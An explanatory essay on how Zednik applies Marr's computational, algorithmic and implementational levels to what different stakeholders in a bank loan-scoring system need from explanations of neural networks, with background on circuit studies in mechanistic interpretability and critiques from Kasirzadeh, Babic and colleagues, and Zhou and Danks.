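# Marr's levels and what different stakeholders need from explanations of neural networks

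## What are Marr's levels, and what is a circuit study?

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people. Many of these systems are neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples, so nobody writes the rules they follow. People want different things from an explanation of such a system, for example when it is used to assess a loan application.

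A bank uses a neural network to score an applicant's risk of default from their income, age and address, and then refuses the loan. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) uses this scenario, among others, to argue that one should always ask to whom a system is interpretable. It suggests that the applicant may want to know what to change to get a lower risk score. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) considers other people in the same scenario. A clerk has to know what goes into each field and which output to pass on. An engineer who has to correct the system needs to know what happens between the inputs and the score. A regulator has to find out whether the network has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk, which could amount to discrimination.

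All four might ask someone to "explain the model", but an answer that serves one of them may be of no use to another. A full account of the network's inner variables could give the engineer what they need and still leave the applicant with no idea what to do. *Interpretable to Whom?* also mentions a conflict of interest, since a lender may worry that applicants who understand the system well will game it. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), a guide to explanation techniques, uses different techniques to explain the same model to a loan officer checking a recommendation and to a customer whom the bank has refused.

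The philosopher Carlos Zednik proposed sorting such requests with a scheme David Marr developed for the study of vision, and matching each group of people to the kind of question it needs answered.

### The cash register

David Marr set out the scheme in his book *Vision* (1982), with a supermarket cash register as his main illustration. He thought one has to understand such a machine at three levels.

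The computational level covers what the machine does and why. What it does is addition, a mapping from pairs of numbers to single numbers, which takes 3 and 4 to 7. Addition has properties that hold however one writes the numbers: order and grouping make no difference, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has an inverse that brings it back to zero. The why half concerns the shop. Why should the register add the prices and not multiply them? Marr's answer is that people already accept certain rules about paying:

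- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as the something.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not affect it either.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves the customer having spent nothing.

These rules are the properties of addition, stated in terms of shopping. Marr says it is a theorem that they define addition. That is a little too strong, because adding hours on a clock face also obeys all four. But they do rule out multiplication, under which a single item priced at zero would make the whole bill zero.

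The algorithmic level describes how the machine gets from the prices to the total, which includes how it represents the numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as 100101 in binary, or as XXXVII in Roman numerals. The choice affects how hard the arithmetic is, and multiplying is much harder in Roman numerals. With ordinary digits, the usual procedure adds each column from right to left and carries. To add 37 and 25, you add 7 and 5, write down 2 and carry 1, then add 1, 3 and 2 to get 6 in the next column. Other procedures would give the same 62.

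The implementational level concerns the physical thing that carries out the procedure. In the shop's cash register, it is wires and transistors. A child doing the sum on paper may follow the same steps with different equipment, and Marr mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays a standard unbeatable game of noughts and crosses. At this level, Marr asks how a physical device realises the algorithm. Zednik recasts this as asking where the steps take place, so the three levels yield four questions: what, why, how and where.

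Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, not of organisation. Biologists often use "level" for size or composition, with cells below organs and organs below the animal, but Marr's three levels all describe the same whole register. One could also ask of a single part, such as the unit that prints the total, what it does and why, by what procedure, and in what hardware. So a study of a network's small components is not implementational just because the components are small.

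Bechtel and Shagrir also defend the "why" half of the computational level, which they think most commentators neglect. Explaining why a computation suits its task requires looking outside the system that performs it. Their example is a group of brainstem cells that receives signals coding how fast the eyes are moving and puts out signals coding where the eyes should be. The cells do this by integration, summing velocity over time. The computation suits the task because it mirrors a relation in the eyes themselves, whose change in position is also the integral of their velocity. No amount of detail about the cells alone would reveal that. Marr made the same point when he said that nobody could understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

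Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". The hardware affects which procedures are practical, but a choice at one level still leaves many options at the others. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) lists rivals to his scheme and warns that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementational levels. A network's connections are in a sense both its program and its wiring, which an ordinary computer keeps separate.

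### Opacity to whom?

People often call neural networks black boxes, or opaque. Zednik takes his definition of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". On this definition, a process is opaque only to a particular agent, because of something that agent does not know.

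Which elements count as relevant also varies. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to include. He also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity, which applies when an agent's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow.

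Zednik explains the weaker notion for machine learning. An element might be a step in turning inputs into outputs, or a momentary state of the system, and it is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the final output. The clerk who knows what to type and what to read off may have all the elements the job requires, while the same system is opaque to the engineer. Read strictly, the definition makes a process opaque to anyone who lacks even one relevant element. Later philosophers have preferred a more gradual definition. Iñaki San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, and Claus Beisbart ties it to how hard it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise.

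It is tempting to think that the engineer at least has no problem, since the engineer can open the file and read every number in the network. Zednik denies this. Developers usually do have those numbers, and they are often the first to call for further explanation. The numbers interact in ways that make the effect of any one of them very hard to predict, and what the network has learned may not map neatly onto any of them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the extreme case. Anyone with the network can write out every calculation it performs on an input, and the resulting trace is a formal proof that this input gives that output. It is also typically a bad explanation, being neither short nor illuminating. (The paper classes such a trace as implementational. Zednik's where-questions are about physical hardware, which is a narrower use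 of the level.)

### The parts of a network

Circuit studies are meant to improve on the trace. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that examines a network's internal computations to explain how they produce its behaviour. A purely behavioural test looks only at which outputs follow which inputs.

A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies numbers from earlier units by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a unit or larger component produces for a particular input, so activations vary with the input.

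Most of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position, called the residual stream. Its components read from this stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. The other main components, multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, work on each position separately. At the end, the network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit.

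Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that both predicts and causally affects a concept's presence. In practice, a feature is often a direction in that space. For example, pushing a language model's activations along one such direction can make the model more or less likely to refuse a request. The survey cautions that this direction may be only part of how the model encodes refusal, or one of several ways it does so.

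A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) represent the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from one component to another that reads its output, and a circuit is a part of this graph. The research programme that made "circuits" a technical term began in 2020, a year after Zednik's article, so anyone who judges which of the four questions a circuit answers is applying his framework to something he did not discuss.

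### How a circuit study proceeds

Researchers first choose a task that is narrow enough to score. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used literal copying, in which the model is given a sequence such as A B C D, some further tokens, and then A B C again, and should continue with D. Tasks tend to look like this because most current methods explain the choice of one token. Barez and colleagues report that behaviour that spans many tokens is still hard to analyse. Researchers also have to decide how finely to divide the network, for instance into whole attention heads or into the connections between them.

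Next, researchers interfere with components to find which ones matter. Ablation switches a component off by replacing its activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or a value from some other input. Patching swaps in the activation that the same component had on a chosen contrasting input. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit studies, takes each behaviour as such a pair, with one clean prompt and one corrupt prompt. For the copying task, the corrupt prompt might replace the first D with K, making K the right continuation.

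Patching then takes three runs. The researchers run the network on the clean prompt and on the corrupt prompt, storing its activations, and then repeat one of these runs with one component's activation replaced by its activation from the other. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the score for D minus the score for K. If putting a head's corrupt activation into the clean run destroys the preference for D, the clean activation was necessary for it. Putting a clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the preference. A negative result on necessity is weak evidence, though, because networks often contain redundant pathways that can compensate for a missing component.

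Doing this by hand is slow, and programs can now do the search. One of them, ACDC, repeatedly deletes the connections whose removal has the least effect on the output.

In a manual study, the researchers also work out what each surviving component does. One head might find the earlier occurrence of the current token, and another might pass on whatever followed it. Without these descriptions, the study would give a wiring diagram but no procedure like the cash register's carrying of digits. The automated pipeline that Bayat Makou and colleagues outline scores, selects and evaluates connections, but has no separate step for describing roles.

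Lastly the researchers measure faithfulness, the degree to which the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour on the task. They leave the circuit running on the clean prompt and overwrite everything outside it. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a study of language models that take audio input, uses this score:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

"Clean" and "corrupt" stand for the full network's performance on the two inputs, and "circuit" for performance with only the circuit intact. If the logit difference is 5 on the clean prompt, 1 on the corrupt prompt, and 4 with the circuit alone, the score is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.75. Other studies compare the whole range of predictions instead of a single difference. *MechRL* (2026) does this and scales the result so that an empty circuit gets 0 and a perfect match with the full network gets 1.

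Such a number depends a good deal on how researchers measure it. Changing the kind of ablation can change the conclusion and, according to *CircuitKIT*, reverse the ranking of search methods. A circuit can also have a good average and still fail on some inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that many evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including connections that the search had rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections.

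They also found that the same task can yield many circuits. They extracted 75 circuits for copying from five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections but could largely replace one another. In every model except the smallest, a core shared across most of the token-frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A faithful circuit is therefore one piece of the network that can do the task under the researchers' test, and a second search might well find a different one.

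## Who needs to know what, on Zednik's account?

Zednik starts from a complaint about explainable AI. Researchers keep devising techniques for explaining neural networks, but they have no agreed standard for judging whether a technique has explained anything. He tries to supply one for techniques that people apply to a network after training, and leaves aside attempts to build systems that would not be opaque in the first place. His argument runs roughly as follows:

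1. A system is opaque to a person who does not know the elements they would need in order to explain it.
2. Which elements those are depends on the person's role, that is, on what they have to do with the system.
3. Marr's questions sort the elements into kinds, because an answer to "what?" cites different things from an answer to "why?", "how?" or "where?".
4. To make a system transparent to someone is therefore to answer the question that their role raises. A technique explains the system to that person only so far as it helps to answer that question.

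Zednik starts from Humphreys's definition of opacity and adds that "explain" can mean several things. Zednik's first preprint illustrates this with a game of pool. The eight-ball moved because another ball hit it, its motion is a mathematical function of the other ball's motion, and it went into the pocket because Johnny wanted to win and believed that sinking it was the way to do so. All three explanations are legitimate, but they are not equally useful to everyone. A computer's behaviour can likewise be explained physically, in terms of magnetised bits of hardware, or mathematically, in terms of binary strings, and sometimes in terms of the goal that a string represents. Zednik concludes that there are many black box problems, depending on who is asking.

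The bank example shows how the second step works. A clerk who types a date of birth as DDMMYYYY, when the system takes YYYYMMDD, will get a meaningless score. A manager who does not know that 0.794 stands for a fairly high risk cannot decide properly about the loan. In both cases someone cannot do their job because they lack a piece of knowledge, and Zednik concludes that this is what they should find out. Some commentators, including John Zerilli and colleagues, deny that opacity hinders anyone except developers. Zednik replies that they overlook how many kinds of people deal with a system. He sets aside differences between individuals in the same role, so he treats two regulators with very different training as having the same needs.

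### The six roles

The roles come from Tomsett and colleagues, who use the word "ecosystem" for a machine-learning system together with everyone who interacts with it or feels its effects. Applied to the bank, with a few additions by Zednik, they are:

- **Developers** build and maintain the system. Tomsett and colleagues call them creators, and separate the owners of the intellectual property from the people who do the building. Zednik adds system administrators and hardware engineers.
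- **Operators** enter the inputs and receive the outputs, like the clerk at the counter.
- **Executors** make decisions informed by the outputs. At the bank these are the more senior staff in the back office.
- **Decision-subjects** are the people the decisions are about, here the loan applicants.
- **Data-subjects** are people whose personal data went into training the system, such as earlier applicants.
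- **Examiners** audit the system, test it for safety or compliance, or investigate it after something has gone wrong. For a loan system they would include financial regulators and an ombudsman.

A person's role is not always obvious. Tomsett and colleagues count the bank's senior staff as the executors, because they set the rule that turns a score into a decision, even though the clerk may tell the applicant about the refusal and may look like the person deciding. One person can also hold several roles. A driver who uses a route-planning app is its operator, executor and decision-subject. For a system that advises doctors, Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the executor is the doctor, who is responsible for the treatment, or the patient, who makes the final decision about it. People can also take on a role later, as a defendant's lawyers do when they appeal against a bail decision and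 start to examine the system behind it.

Zednik himself sorted the roles by question; Tomsett and colleagues do not mention Marr. They describe each role by its goals and ask whether people in it need explanations of particular outputs, information about the system's workings and training data, or both. They think that executors mostly need explanations of outputs. Data-subjects, who never see an output in that role, can use only the information about workings and data. A data-subject might want to know what would happen if the bank deleted their record. Deleting it would not change a neural network until somebody retrained it, but it would immediately affect a system that compares each new applicant with stored records.

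### What the network computes and what it tracks

Zednik writes f for the system's own mapping from input states to output states. If the clerk enters an INCOME of 24,000, a D.O.B. of 19980314 and a HOME_ADDRESS, and the system returns a RISK of 0.794, that is one entry in f. (Zednik gives the variables and the score, but the input values here are invented.) A full answer to the what-question would give the value of RISK for every possible combination of inputs.

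The other relation, f′, holds between things outside the computer. The number in INCOME represents the money an applicant earns, and the string in HOME_ADDRESS represents the place where the applicant lives. Among real borrowers, income, age and address are related to whether people repay or default, and these regularities make up f′. Someone who asks a why-question wants to know which regularity the system's mapping corresponds to. The answer to "why 0.794?" might therefore be that people who earn this little at this age have often failed to repay, and that the network learned this pattern from the bank's records.

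Zednik takes this idea from the philosopher Oron Shagrir. It also fits the brainstem cells that control eye movements, where f and f′ are both integration.

Zednik describes the how-question as a search for the intermediate states s₁, s₂, … sₙ, and the transitions between them, that lead from the input state to the output state. He thinks a loan system is more likely to combine its inputs into abstract categories of its own than to simply add up weighted amounts of age and income. For illustration, he supposes that these categories roughly match words for character, such as "honest", "persevering" or "foolhardy". For example, a bank employee might notice nothing unusual about an applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme, while the network combines several data points, puts the applicant in the category that we might call foolhardy, and gives them a high score. A developer who knew about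 that category could try to correct it.

Finally, the where-question is about the physical components, p₁, p₂, … pₘ, in which those states and transitions occur. For the bank's system, these might be chips in an ordinary server. Someone who knew that a faulty chip carried out one of the steps could replace the chip.

A mapping can give the right outputs and still correspond to the wrong thing in the world. In the usual illustration, a neural network learns to tell photographs of enemy tanks from photographs of friendly ones. The friendly tanks were all photographed on a sunny day and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network sorts the pictures correctly by recognising the weather. Zednik calls the story probably apocryphal, and the writer Gwern Branwen maintains a collection of its many versions. It still shows the difference between asking what a network does and asking why it does it.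 The network does sort these pictures into friend and enemy, but an explanation of why it sorts them that way has to refer to the weather.

The story also shows that an explanation has to specify which environment it refers to. Zednik allows f′ to be in either the environment the system learned from or the one where people use it. Cloud and enemy tanks went together in the photographs, so the network's mapping corresponded to a real regularity there, but it would not on a battlefield. Marr used "why" to ask what makes a computation appropriate to its task, and the tank network's computation is not appropriate. Zednik's why-question therefore has to cover regularities that nobody wanted the system to learn. Otherwise it would not help an examiner who suspects discrimination.

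### Two readings of "why"

Some researchers read Marr's "why" differently from Shagrir. Many who model human thinking with probability theory also say they work at Marr's computational level, meaning that they ask what problem the mind has to solve and what an ideal solution would look like. Bayesian models, the best-known kind, describe how a rational agent should revise its beliefs given new data.

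Bechtel and Shagrir compare Marr's approach with the Bayesian one. Both go beyond the machinery inside the head and aim to explain through a mathematical description. Marr wanted to characterise the function that the system really computes, even if in idealised form, whereas the Bayesian describes the function that it should compute and assumes that the real system comes close. Marr did write that what a system computes is "optimal in some sense", which gives the Bayesian reading some support.

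Bechtel and Shagrir also give the environment a larger role in explanation. Early vision detects edges by a calculation that amounts to taking derivatives of the image, which picks out sharp changes in brightness. It uses derivatives rather than, say, exponentials because sharp changes in reflected light often lie along the edges of objects, so the calculation preserves a relation already in the scene. Bayesians have answered that their models also often rest on explicit assumptions about the environment, and Bechtel and Shagrir accept that the two sides may not disagree much on this point.

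In the loan case, the readings can give different answers. Suppose RISK is an estimate of the probability of default. The bank's records contain five earlier borrowers very similar to the applicant, and four of them defaulted, although only one borrower in ten defaults overall. On Shagrir's reading, the network gives a score of 0.794 because about 80% of the similar borrowers defaulted and its mapping reflects that. Someone who asks about the ideal solution will object that five people are very little evidence. If they give the overall rate the weight of ten more borrowers, one of whom defaulted, their best estimate is (4 + 1) / (5 + 10), or about 0.33. On that view, the system has solved its problem poorly.

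Zednik's account depends on Shagrir's reading, because a regulator who suspects discrimination has to know what this bank's network has learned, and a description of the ideal estimator alone would not be enough to show this.

### Who asks which question?

Operators, according to Zednik, mostly ask what. A description of the inputs and outputs makes the system transparent enough for their purposes.

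Zednik assigns the why-question to four of the other roles. An executor has to know that the score is 0.794 but, more importantly, has to interpret it as a sign of serious financial risk. An examiner who worries about foreign birthplaces is also asking a why-question, because the worry concerns a regularity that the network may have learned. For decision-subjects and data-subjects, Zednik appeals to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. As he reads it, data-subjects have a right to know which personal information a system represents, but not how the system encodes or manipulates it. A refused applicant may likewise have a right to know which factors counted against them, such as a low income, but not how the system calculated the result.

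Zednik added that "may" later. His first preprint stated without qualification that the regulation allows applicants to know the factors, whereas the revised preprint acknowledges a dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation and what such a right would guarantee. Zednik thinks his framework could help with the second question. Some lawyers read the GDPR as granting people "meaningful information about the logic involved", and he suggests taking "logic" to mean the regularities that the system has learned. Speaking to Pauli (2022) in *AI4SD Interview with Professor Carlos Zednik*, he said that applicants cannot use a right to know why the bank refused them as long as nobody knows what would count as an answer.

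Zednik gives another reason for answering these two groups' "why" questions but not their "what" or "how" questions. He says that people own their personal data, but the company providing the system owns the data structures and processes that handle them. This argument is about what people are entitled to rather than what they need to know.

Zednik concludes that for several groups, making a system transparent means looking at the environment in which it learned and in which people now use it, not inside the system. He expects this to surprise people, because talk of black boxes suggests that the remedy is to look inside. If he is right, even an accurate description of the network's internal parts does not directly meet these groups' needs.

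Developers are the stakeholders who have to look inside a network, because they have to change it. If they know an intermediate state or transition, they can alter it to change the output. Changing an input also changes the output, but Zednik expects changes to the intermediate steps to have wider and more systematic effects. In the interview with Pauli, recorded in November 2021, he compared the developer's aim to repairing a car engine, where a mechanic looks for the faulty part instead of throwing away the whole engine. Developers who found that a network was biased had little choice but to retrain it, which was slow and subject to random variation, because nobody knew how to isolate the parameters responsible. Zednik was working on that problem with a doctoral student and called it really difficult.

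Where-questions also matter mainly to developers. Although most systems run on standard hardware, Zednik notes that some networks, such as those that process images in self-driving cars, increasingly run on neuromorphic chips. These chips imitate the nervous system in their design and have advantages in speed and power consumption. Engineers have to choose such hardware and maintain it. After a fatal crash, they may also need to know where the data are so that they can recover what the car was processing in its last moments, even if the system no longer works.

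The matching of stakeholders to questions has exceptions, some of which Zednik points out himself. A system that runs "in the cloud" runs on particular machines in a particular country, and countries regulate stored data differently. People who normally ask why-questions may therefore have where-questions too. Applicants and earlier customers may want to know which jurisdiction their data are in, and examiners may have to enforce limits on exporting the data. Developers also need to know what the system does before they can decide how to change it.

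Examiners are harder to place because Zednik's revised preprint is inconsistent about them. In the section that matches roles to questions, he gives them why-questions, as he does in the first preprint. But in the conclusion he refers to "creators' and examiners' questions about how the system does what it does", and he does not explain the change. The difference matters a good deal for an auditor, who would mostly look at the environment to answer why-questions but would have to look inside the network to answer how-questions. The article was published in *Philosophy & Technology*, online in 2019 and in print in 2021. In the abstract of that version, Zednik says only that different stakeholders are likely to ask different questions, so the abstract does not show whether the published article repeats the inconsistency.

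### Heatmaps, feature detectors and diagnostic classifiers

The framework can serve as a standard only if it shows which techniques help which stakeholders. Zednik applies it mainly to three techniques.

A heatmap marks the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation is one way to make a heatmap, and Zednik illustrates it with work by Montavon and colleagues on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The method works backwards from the network's answer. At each layer, it uses the activations and connection weights to divide each unit's responsibility among the units of the layer before. In the simplest version, if a unit has a responsibility of 10 and received an input of 3 from one earlier unit and 1 from another, the first gets 7.5 and the second 2.5. Repeating this back to the input layer gives a value for every pixel.

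Zednik thinks heatmaps answer what-questions in unusual detail, because they show which elements of the input make a difference to f. If a clerk gets an absurdly high RISK value and the heatmap shows that date of birth carries more responsibility than surname, a wrongly formatted date is a more likely cause than a misspelled surname. Developers can use the same information to drop parts of the input that hardly matter, such as pixels at the edge of an image. An attacker who knows which elements carry the most responsibility can also make small changes to them that a human would not notice but that produce a completely different output.

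Sometimes a heatmap also answers a why-question. In the digit example, the highlighted pixels look like a 2 and not like a 7, and Zednik concludes that the network outputs "2" because the image depicts a 2. This seems a bit hasty, since the only ink in the picture is a 2, and any map that merely traced the ink would look like one too. The tank example is more convincing because the picture contains both a tank and a sky, and the highlighted pixels could resemble either. If the map highlighted clouds, a commander would know not to rely on the system, and a war-crimes court could later use the map as evidence. Friendly crews would have some reason to feel safer if it highlighted tanks.

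All this depends on people recognising what the highlighted elements depict. Machine-learning systems often pick up subtle regularities that nobody has a name for, and a heatmap is of limited use in those cases. Zednik mentions two alternatives. LIME approximates the network with a simple linear formula, and LORE approximates it with a set of readable rules. Both cover only a limited range of inputs and may oversimplify or misrepresent what the network does.

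For how-questions he turns first to feature detectors. A variable inside a network counts as one if it meets three conditions: it responds reliably when some feature is present, no other variable is similarly sensitive to that feature, and it makes a significant difference to the output. His example is a study by Bau and colleagues of networks that generate realistic photographs, among them scenes with churches. The researchers searched for units, or clusters of units, whose activity went with recognisable things in the pictures, such as trees. They then switched the units off or on. By doing so they could control whether trees appeared in the scene, without spoiling the rest of the image. They also found the units responsible for visual flaws, such as patches of texture where there should have been none, and got rid of the flaws by switching those units off. (Strictly speaking, as Zednik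 notes, a unit that helps to draw a tree is a feature generator.)

Zednik regards this as a model answer to a how-question, largely because the researchers could use their findings to improve the network. It also meets a requirement he takes from cognitive science, where researchers usually explain behaviour in terms of abstract states and seldom list interactions between individual neurons. If the network ran on neuromorphic chips and the detectors occupied only a few units, an engineer could also use the study to learn where the processing happens. But the technique fails when a network spreads the work over a whole layer or more. Zednik thinks networks are very likely to do this, given what decades of debate in cognitive science have shown about them.

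The last technique addresses that problem. Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that read an arithmetic expression one symbol at a time and work out its value. A network could solve 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) recursively, by finishing each bracket before using its result. Then 2 − 3 gives −1, adding 7 gives 6, and 5 − 6 gives −1. Or it could work cumulatively, by keeping a running total from the left and flipping the signs where the brackets require it. Then 5 − 2 gives 3, adding 3 gives 6, and subtracting 7 gives −1. Both strategies give −1, so the final answer doesn't show which one a network follows.

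But the strategies produce different intermediate values. Just after reading the 3, a network using the recursive strategy should hold the value −1, and one using the cumulative strategy should hold 6. To find out which value the network held, the researchers used diagnostic classifiers, secondary networks that take the first network's internal activations as input and produce a number. They compared these numbers with the values expected under each strategy. Over whole expressions, the numbers fitted the cumulative strategy better.

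Zednik accepts this as an answer to a how-question because it traces something like the program the network runs, and it works even if no single unit holds the running total. He also sees serious drawbacks. Researchers have to know beforehand which programs the network might be running, so the method would not identify a third strategy that nobody had thought of. It is also unclear how to use a classifier's output to change the network's behaviour, which is the main reason developers ask how-questions. The method is also of little help with where-questions, since it shows only that the information is somewhere in the system.

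Zednik sees a shared weakness in these techniques, which work best when a network's variables stand for things that people can recognise. Cognitive scientists used to assume that they could describe the brain's processes in such terms. Many now use mathematical methods that simplify a system or reduce the number of dimensions needed to describe it, and they can still predict its behaviour and intervene on it. Zednik thinks explainable AI may come to rely partly on similar methods. That might suit developers, but he admits that ordinary people need to know why a bank has rejected their loan application. Where only specialists can follow the explanation, he suggests that courts and others may have to rely on expert witnesses.

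## Does each group really have its own kind of question?

On Zednik's account, when a refused loan applicant asks why, the answer is a regularity: people who earn this little at this age have often failed to repay. The applicant might believe this and still feel that nobody has answered the question. Perhaps they wanted to know what gives the bank the right to refuse them because of how other people behaved.

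### Explanation or justification?

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that a justification is what matters to people in the applicant's position. They draw on a distinction in the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they moved anyone. In one of their examples, John suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease, so he gives blood at a donation van, knowing that the service will test it and tell him the result. His wish to be tested explains why he gave blood but does not justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

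Courts already separate a judge's motives from the justification for a ruling. An appeal judge reads the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and asks whether they are sound. The appeal judge does not try to discover what really moved the trial judge, who may be a former prosecutor with a bias towards the police. Babic and colleagues want people to judge automated decisions in the same way. They mainly criticise techniques such as LIME, which they think are presented as revealing motivating reasons but cannot do so. A straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere, so the formula that LIME produces for one refused applicant will not fit another. They conclude that what matters to applicants is "a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation".

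Zednik's why-question falls somewhere between the two. It comes from Marr's question about what makes a computation appropriate, but its answer is only a regularity, and a real regularity can still be a bad basis for a decision.

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, makes this complaint against Zednik by name. In her example, an algorithm recommends rejecting Nora, a competent job candidate. Suppose the algorithm uses gender as one of its features, and the true explanation for its recommendation is that Nora is a woman. Nora can understand this explanation, and it is correct, but she has no reason to accept it as a good one. Kasirzadeh thinks a framework built on what people need to know leaves out the social and moral values by which they judge what they are told.

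She also cites a study of systems that allocate scarce health care to the patients who would benefit most. Measuring benefit by predicted costs led to morally troubling results for Black patients. Here the correct answer to Zednik's why-question is that the scores track costs. But that regularity doesn't justify using costs as the measure, so somebody still has to defend that choice.

The best reply to both critics is that a justification usually depends on knowing what the system tracks. Two examples in *Justifiability and AI* show this. In the first, a hospital treats the sickest patients during a flu outbreak, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The rule may be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure fails to detect sickness in Black patients. To find out, someone has to ask whether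 the scores track sickness or only signs of sickness that are easier to see in white patients, which is a why-question in Zednik's sense.

The other example is a queue of 100 people for kidney transplants. All 50 white patients come first, although they are older and in worse health than the 50 Black patients. Tom, who is Black, is in position 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how this order could be justifiable, but they allow that someone might defend it as the result of a random draw. That defence works only if the draw really happened, which the list alone does not prove. A fair draw would put all the white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so Tom should ask for evidence. Babic and colleagues make a similar exception in their analogy with the courts, where an appeal judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

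So an applicant may need someone who has studied the system to say what it tracks, and the bank to defend using it. Zednik could fairly answer that he set out to say what explains a system, and that defending a decision is a separate job. But then a system can be fully transparent to applicants, in his sense, without anyone answering their main complaint.

### People who share a role

Kasirzadeh also thinks the six roles leave out philosophers, ethicists, social scientists and other critics, whom she calls "normativity thinkers". Most of these critics are not examiners, because they have neither the task of auditing or investigating a system nor special access to it. The omission seems real, but adding a seventh role would easily fix it.

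Differences between people in the same role are harder to deal with. Zednik sets these aside, though he concedes that background knowledge, training and preferences affect which explanations a person is receptive to. Setting them aside is reasonable if they only affect how to phrase an answer. For example, a regulator with a degree in statistics and one with a degree in law might need the same fact in different words.

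Differences in aims are a bigger problem, because they can change the question. Of two people whom the bank has refused, one might want to apply again in six months and need to know what to change. That person is asking about f, the system's own mapping, or at least the part of it close to their case, such as whether the score would fall if they paid off a credit card. The other might suspect discrimination, be thinking of suing, and need to know which regularity the system has learned. Zednik treats both as decision-subjects and gives them both the why-question.

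The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) of a paper by Yishan Zhou and David Danks describes a scheme that starts from aims. Zhou and Danks sort people by what they require from the technology, whatever their social role, and end up with three overlapping groups:

- **Engineers** want to improve a system or adapt it to new uses, so they need to know about the causal processes inside it.
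- **Users** want to do their jobs with it. They need to know what it can and cannot do, and in which circumstances to use it.
- **Affectees** are the people on whom it has an effect. They have little control over its design, so they need to know how changing their own inputs would change the output.

For example, someone whom a face-recognition system fails to recognise cannot adjust the camera, but they can move the hair out of their eyes.

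This scheme matches Zednik's for engineers but not for the applicant. Zhou and Danks have affected people ask how a change in the inputs would change the output. That is a question about f, so in Zednik's terms it is a what-question, which he assigns mainly to operators. Each scheme covers one of the things an applicant might want, so neither is simply wrong. But if two careful schemes can assign different questions to the same person, a person's role alone does not determine which question they have.

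Zhou and Danks expect that someone who belongs to several groups will rarely have conflicting needs, since they think people rarely hold different roles at the same time. A driver using a route-planning app looks like a counterexample, because the driver is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. It seems better to say that a person has a separate question for each thing they have to do with the system.

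Other researchers go further and include the listener in the definition of an explanation. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, say that an explanation has to produce understanding in its audience. On their definition, people reach that understanding by reasoning about transparent information, using what they already know, in a particular context. They give the example of a light switch. Someone may know that flipping it turns on the bulb, which is enough to use it. Someone else may know that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats a filament, which also helps them understand other electrical devices. Each account suits a different listener, and someone given the wrong one may not understand it at all.

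This casts doubt on Zednik's claim that answering the right question makes a system transparent. He defines opacity as a lack of knowledge, whereas Sokol and Flach say that explanations should produce understanding, not knowledge. An applicant could memorise a correct statement of the regularity without being able to draw any conclusions from it. Zednik could reply that matching questions to stakeholders determines which facts to convey, and that somebody still has to put them in a form the listener can use. The right kind of answer would then be necessary but not sufficient. That weaker claim is more plausible, and it is compatible with Sokol and Flach's definition.

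### What examiners and applicants may ask about the inside

Zednik is inconsistent about whether examiners ask why or how. He supports "why" with one example, a regulator who wants to know whether the system associates a foreign birthplace with high risk. But examiners also test systems for safety and investigate accidents, and may need to ask other questions when they do.

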